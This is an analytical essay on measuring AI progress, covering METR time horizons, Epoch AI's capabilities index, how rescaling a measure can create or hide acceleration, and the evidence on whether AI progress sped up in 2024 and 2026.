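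He also suggests that the exponential comes from human completion times, which rise by multiples as tasks get harder for people. Suppose each step in difficulty makes a task take ten times as long. If AI improved by one step a year, its time horizons would be 1, 10 and 100 minutes in successive years, and the growth would be exponential only because of how long people take. Lewis takes this as a reason to use the logarithm of minutes, on which progress looks steadier. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found complicates this, because it means that difficulty for AI does not follow the logarithm of human time everywhere.

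The argument from plausibility has the same limits here as for reading scores. It is strong against the idea that minutes measure amounts of capability, since hardly anyone uses "capability" to mean something that more than doubled with that one update. But it depends on a shared sense of what capability is, and Lewis wonders whether the concept is too vague to have a correct scale. He does accept that some scales are worse than others. Capability is surely closer to linear in the ECI, for example, than in the ECI raised to the power of 250. That concession supports a stronger conclusion than Lewis draws, because large differences in gains can remain however we stretch the scale, within the range we have reason to take seriously.

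### What can be said for the scales

METR's scale could be defended on the grounds that minutes are real units. The second hour of a task is as long as the first, and we don't have to assume a curve to know that. Nguyen and Fithian consider this link to an outside scale the chart's key idea, and cite the Lexile Framework for reading as an earlier example. The unit is also fairly robust to the choice of engineers. If METR had timed people who were twice as fast at everything, every time horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would be the same.

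This is a good defence of a narrower claim. "This AI model can do software tasks twice as long" has a definite meaning, and an employer who pays by the hour may care about that. But the AI model isn't necessarily twice as capable, and the minutes may not apply to other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite two attempts to extend the method, METR's own with tasks about videos and another with a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Human time predicted AI success poorly in both.

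Epoch AI offers a different defence, warning that other things we care about need not be linear in the ECI. For example, when the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. This answers the objection that equal gains on the ECI don't add equal numbers of minutes to the time horizon. But it doesn't support the word "impressive", because how impressed people are is another thing that need not be linear in the ECI.

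Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, hopes to avoid these problems with a unit that does not depend on the AI models taking the test. The models have to continue sequences such as H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O (the first letters of the chemical elements' symbols). A small language model serves as a reference machine. The difficulty of a question, in bits, is the size of the smallest hint that leads this machine to the right continuation, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) it processes on the way. Each extra bit doubles the work of a systematic search for the answer. An AI model's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time.

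The measure worked reasonably well on 51 questions and 12 AI models. Success fell as the number of bits rose (a rank correlation of −0.79), and the models' abilities correlated at 0.76 with the ECI. But the number of bits depends on the reference machine. With three different machines, the strongest AI model's success rate fell to one third at 190, 283 and 178 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls the bits a ratio scale, but they raise the same question as minutes. Going from 100 bits to 110 and from 110 to 120 are equal steps in bits, but the second adds 1,024 times as much search as the first, so someone still has to decide whether to measure capability by the bits or by the search.

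Whether the units are equal matters little for forecasting. Ho and colleagues predicted scores from capabilities fairly well, with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks that had more than 25 scores. Their index also predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks did, with an R² of 0.85 against a median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. Respacing the index would not change these predictions, just as respacing test scores would not change a college's forecasts of its students' grades.

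## Can we tell whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down?

Changing the spacing between scores on an index doesn't change its forecasts, but it can turn an acceleration into steady progress or even a slowdown. Most recent claims that AI progress is speeding up are based on the ECI, a closely related index, or METR's time horizons, so they depend on how those scales space AI models.

### What the measures show

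Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the capability of the best AI model at each date, and used a computer to find where the lines should meet, which was April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 units a year afterwards, about 1.95 times as fast. When they converted capability to a time horizon in minutes, the horizon's doubling time fell from 6.4 months to 3.3 months.

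They designed this method as an alarm that goes off when progress becomes more than twice as fast, and the 2024 change fell just short of that. In simulations without any speed-up, the alarm went off 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise in the scores and the length of the record. Even if it caught every real doubling in speed, it would be only 2.6 times as likely to go off after a doubling as when there was no speed-up, so an alarm would raise the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 72%.

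Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight growth curves on four measures. The researchers fitted each curve to early results, used it to predict the next six months, then added another result and repeated the process. On three of the measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics questions), the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose roughly 2 to 3 times as fast.

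A single straight line predicted best on the fourth measure, a set of coding tasks called WeirdML. This is only weak evidence against a speed-up, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. But the other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies have trained their models hardest.

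For its newest estimate, METR staff spent eleven weeks in 2026 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They concluded that Anthropic's AI models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and shows progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' AI models, as Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

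METR also drew on other internal evidence, but it discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders must rely mainly on the index. The estimate has practical consequences. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

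The estimate also depends on whether unreleased AI models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the released models alone could reflect a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, with no other change in speed. Adding the latest internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and Mowshowitz thinks that including them rules out the single jump.

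Part of Anthropic's speed-up may be catching up with other companies. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, spring 2026) reported that Mythos looked like six months of progress in two on Anthropic's index, but was on trend on an outside estimate of its ECI. A reader replied that the ECI estimate was converted from Anthropic's scores. Changing a scale's zero and unit cannot turn three times the usual speed into the usual speed. The results therefore probably differ because the first compares Mythos with earlier Claude models, while the second compares it with the best AI models from any company, which Anthropic had been behind.

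The ECI gives a crude check on the whole field. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in the November 2026 *Epoch Brief*. That is a rise of about 19 points a year, compared with about 16 on the steeper of Ho and colleagues' two slopes. Two AI models are too few to establish a trend, but a speed-up by a factor of about 1.2 is closer to METR's estimate for all companies than to its estimate for Anthropic.

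### Claims of slowing

Claims that AI progress is slowing seldom include a measured rate of progress. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, describes a Stanford study that concluded in November 2026 that scaling (training larger AI models with more computing power and data) is hitting limits. But scaling is only one source of progress. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so progress could speed up even while scaling slowed.

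*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives figures for the length of real work that AI models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. Time horizons estimated from the ECI were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

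This is good evidence that benchmark time horizons overstate the length of real jobs that AI models can do. It is weaker evidence of a slowdown, because growth can fall short of a forecast and still be faster than it was a year earlier. Overstating every time horizon by the same factor also would not change the measured speed of progress, since dividing them all by 33 leaves the doubling time unchanged.

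In early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time at about 3.5 months, down from METR's original estimate of 7 months, and described a possible return to 7 months by the end of the year. Later evidence suggests that this slowdown is not happening. Claude Fable 5.2's record was above Epoch AI's earlier trend for reasoning models. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, METR found in November that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

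The latest points on METR's chart are too uncertain to show a small speedup or slowdown. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.5 months, that range covers 13 months of progress.

### Turning a curve into a straight line

Stretching a scale can make a gradual speed-up appear or disappear, both for AI models and for pupils. Suppose the time horizon of AI models starts at 1 hour and doubles every 3.5 months for a year, then every 7 months for the next year. It grows to about 11 hours after the first year and about 35 after the second. On a logarithmic chart, progress is half as fast in the second year as in the first, but measured in hours, the yearly gain rises from about 10 to about 25.

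The general rule follows from calculus. Let C be the best AI model's score, v the speed at which it is rising, and a the rate at which that speed is changing. After a smooth transformation h, the rate of change of the speed is:

h′(C) × a + h″(C) × v²

Here h′ is how much h stretches the scale at C, and h″ is how quickly the stretching changes as scores rise. As long as there is any progress, v² is positive, so we can choose an h that makes the second term cancel or outweigh the first.

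If we replace each score with the date on which the best AI model first reached it, progress always follows a straight line, advancing exactly one year per year. This scale is like a grade equivalent, on which the typical pupil gains one grade a year by definition.

The most dramatic of Epoch AI's eight curves, a + b/(t₀ − t) with a and b constant, goes to infinity at the date t₀, but even this curve can become a straight line on another scale. If we replace each score y with −1/(y − a), the curve becomes (t − t₀)/b, which rises at a constant rate. Epoch AI's comparison is therefore evidence about the shape of progress on the ECI, but the same progress could have a different shape on another scale.

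To remove a gradual doubling of speed, we would have to stretch the lower part of the scale about twice as much as the upper part. Lord's cubic scale and Ballou's respaced mathematics test involved stretching by similar factors. If the 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's index built up gradually, it could therefore come from the spacing of the index. Removing the 1.4-fold speed-up for all companies would take even less stretching.

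### Why a sudden break is sturdier

A sudden change of slope is harder to explain away. Suppose the best AI model's capability reaches a level C₀ at the moment of the break, rising at speed v₁ just before and v₂ just after. A smooth transformation multiplies both speeds by the same slope, so their ratio does not change:

(h′(C₀) × v₂) / (h′(C₀) × v₁) = v₂ / v₁

The stretching cancels because the frontier is at the same level on both sides of the break, just as it cancels for two pupils with the same score. Equal speeds stay equal on the new scale, so smooth stretching cannot create a break either.

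We can check this with Ho and colleagues' slopes. Let the break come at a capability of 1.7, about where the best AI models stood in early 2024, and convert capability to minutes with their formula. On the capability scale, the gain after the break is just under twice the gain before it, whatever period we compare. In minutes, the ratio depends on the period:

| Period on each side of the break | Gain before, in minutes | Gain after, in minutes | Ratio |
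|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.0 | 63.7 | 16 |
| 3 months | 1.5 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 month | 0.56 | 1.28 | 2.3 |
| 1 day | 0.019 | 0.038 | 1.97 |

Over a year, most of the apparent speed-up comes from the stretching. Over a day, the two scales practically agree.

Leading AI models come out weeks or months apart, so nobody can measure progress over a day. The straight lines in these studies describe average speeds over a year or more, so the choice of scale still affects them. Data can show a break that doesn't depend on the scale only if the break is sharp enough to distinguish from a gentle curve. Epoch AI found that several gradually accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so the break is not that clear.

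A jump at the break also weakens the argument. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models starts above the other line, so the two speeds are measured at different levels of capability. If capability jumped by 0.2 units, for example, the ratio of speeds in minutes would be about 2.1 times the ratio in capability units, because each capability unit covers more minutes at the higher level.

The derivation also assumes that the scale itself is smooth. Suppose the scale has a kink at C₀, so that it stretches capability by a factor k₁ just below that level and k₂ just above. The measured ratio of speeds is then:

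(k₂ / k₁) × (v₂ / v₁)

A kink with k₂ twice as large as k₁ would make steady progress seem to double in speed. But the kink would have to lie at the level the best AI models happened to reach in spring 2024.

### Did the tests change in 2024?

Lewis argues that there may be a kink at about that level. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, most of them testing mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models, which are especially good at these tasks, arrived at about the same time. Lewis suspects that the ECI shifted from measuring general performance towards measuring what reasoning models do best, which would make their progress look faster.

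Lewis's evidence is that benchmarks released since 2024 discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as older ones. Sharper benchmarks need not create a break, because the ECI formula estimates a separate slope for each benchmark. But the fitting procedure includes a penalty that pulls the slopes down. When Lewis removed it, the newer benchmarks were about twice as steep as the older ones. If those slopes are right, the index overstates gains on newer benchmarks by about a third (2 divided by 1.5). This figure is rough because removing the penalty changes the other estimates too, but it suggests that the penalty accounts for only part of a 1.95-fold speed-up.

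The rest could come from the change in what the benchmarks test, which is Lewis's proposed explanation of the 2024 break.

Lewis also makes an objection to the index that applies beyond 2024. If AI progress were slowing while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of capability, scores could rise much as they would with steady progress and similar benchmarks. We can use the fitting procedure to distinguish these cases only by assuming that every benchmark has the same curve.

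METR's chart may have a similar kink. The easiest quarter of its tasks are mostly single software actions, while most of the others require a chain of steps. An AI model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a ten-step task 35% of the time. If it improves to 95% per step, it completes the task 60% of the time. That improvement multiplies the odds of success by 2.1 on a single step and by 2.8 on the chain. METR's formula uses one slope per AI model for tasks of every length, so it cannot allow for this difference.

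Lewis found that the share of METR's tasks that AI models completed began to rise faster at about 25%, where the tasks change from single actions to longer ones. Ho and colleagues had noted that METR's data showed a speed-up of about 1.75 in 2024, similar to their own. If both scales switch to sharper tests at about the same level of capability, METR's data does not independently confirm their result.

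WeirdML fits this explanation because it is a single benchmark with no such switch, and it shows no break. The result also fits Epoch AI's suggestion that companies have not trained AI models for WeirdML's unusual conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, but it does show that the ECI and METR's chart could both have a kink in the wrong place. The 2024 break is therefore less certain than it would seem from the algebra alone.

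Anthropic's index has a separate problem at the top. Bot Mutiny reports that the company's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that AI models already score close to the maximum. On a logistic curve, a rise from 95% to 99% counts as more than twice the gain in capability of a rise from 90% to 95%. If the true curve approached 100% more quickly, part of the measured speed-up would come from the choice of curve. Faulty questions would have the opposite effect, because a model that cannot score above 97% on a flawed benchmark will seem to stop improving.

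Adding new tasks to a test can bend the trend it measures. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements, and Newsroom America reports that the update adds much longer tasks than the old set contained. Nguyen and Fithian had warned in October that there is no reason to expect longer tasks to keep the same relation between human time and difficulty for AI. A bend in the chart where the measurements start to depend on the new tasks would therefore be weak evidence of a change in the speed of progress.

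### Same level or same date?

Companies reach the same level of capability on different dates, which offers a way to tell a kink in the scale from a real speed-up. A kink should bend each company's line when that company reaches the level where the kink occurs, whereas a general speed-up should bend every line on the same date.

Take three invented companies that each gain 12 points a year until their lines bend, and 24 points a year afterwards:

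| Company | Score in January 2024 | If the scale has a kink at 100 | If everyone speeds up in January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 100 | Bends in January 2024, at 100 | Bends in January 2024, at 100 |
| Birch | 91 | Bends in October 2024, at 100 | Bends in January 2024, at 91 |
| Cedar | 82 | Bends in July 2025, at 100 | Bends in January 2024, at 82 |

Alder's line is identical in both cases, so a chart of the leading company alone cannot distinguish them.

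We can also run the test without units of capability by counting how many months after Alder each company reaches a given level. If the only change is a kink in the scale, Birch stays nine months behind at every level. If everyone speeds up, Birch gains the nine points from 91 to 100 in only four and a half months, so its lag at 100 shrinks to four and a half months. Stretching the scale cannot change these lags, because they depend only on when each company reached each level.

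Copying between companies complicates the test. Suppose Alder invents a better training method and Birch adopts it nine months later. Birch's line then bends nine months after Alder's, at about the same level, so a real speed-up looks like uneven intervals in the scale. Companies that learn from the leader can also close the gap even when the leader has not sped up.

Non-reasoning models, which don't use the new method, would help with the first problem. If they rose past the critical level without a bend, it would be hard to blame the scale for the bend among reasoning models. Lewis could still reply that the newer benchmarks favour reasoning models, so researchers would also need to repeat the comparison on a fixed set of benchmarks.

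Nobody appears to have run this test. Epoch AI comes closest with its separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, but it does not compare when different companies' lines bend. METR's estimate of 1.4 pools all the companies, so it can't show whether they sped up at the same date or at the same level. Ho and colleagues simulated cases in which just a quarter of AI models speed up, but only to see how quickly their alarm would go off.

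The leading companies' AI models may be too close in ability to give a convincing result. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress, and noisy scores make it hard to date a bend that precisely. Models from slower developers would be more informative, as would small models that reach the leaders' level a year or two after them, but researchers would need to test these models on the same benchmarks as the leaders.

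### Claims that need only order and dates

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest ECI in November 2026, and it would rank first under any increasing transformation of the index. A different mix of benchmarks could still put another AI model first, and small leads may be due to noise. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version of the index that better estimates this uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between AI models.

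A lead in months also holds on any scale. Among the well-known AI models that Ho and colleagues list, the first from Anthropic to pass the March 2023 version of GPT-4 was Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024. Anthropic was therefore about a year behind at that level. But "six months of progress in two" requires equal units, as does METR's finding that Anthropic made about two years of past progress in one, because both compare AI models' recent gains with earlier gains lower on the scale.

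We can also track progress without a scale of capability by measuring how much computation it takes to reach a fixed level. For example, we could compare the computation needed to train an AI model as good as GPT-4 in 2023 with the computation needed two years later. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to about a sixth each year, although their estimates range from no fall to a fall to a fiftieth. Their calculation assumes that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of computation, so it depends on the spacing of the capability scale, unlike a direct comparison of AI models at the same level.

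Revenue is measured in money, so it doesn't need a test scale. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Sales growth is speeding up by these figures, but Todd attributes much of the change to Anthropic, which is growing fast and makes up a larger share of the total than before. Revenue also depends on prices, marketing and the supply of chips.

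Anyone can note the date when an AI model first does a particular task. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, an AI model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. AI models have not yet done some other tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's researchers found none of the tests useful.

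A series of such firsts does not measure how fast AI is progressing, because three in one month may be smaller steps than one in the month before. But if forecasters predict when AI models will first do particular tasks, they can later check whether the models did them sooner or later than expected, without deciding how large any of the steps was.
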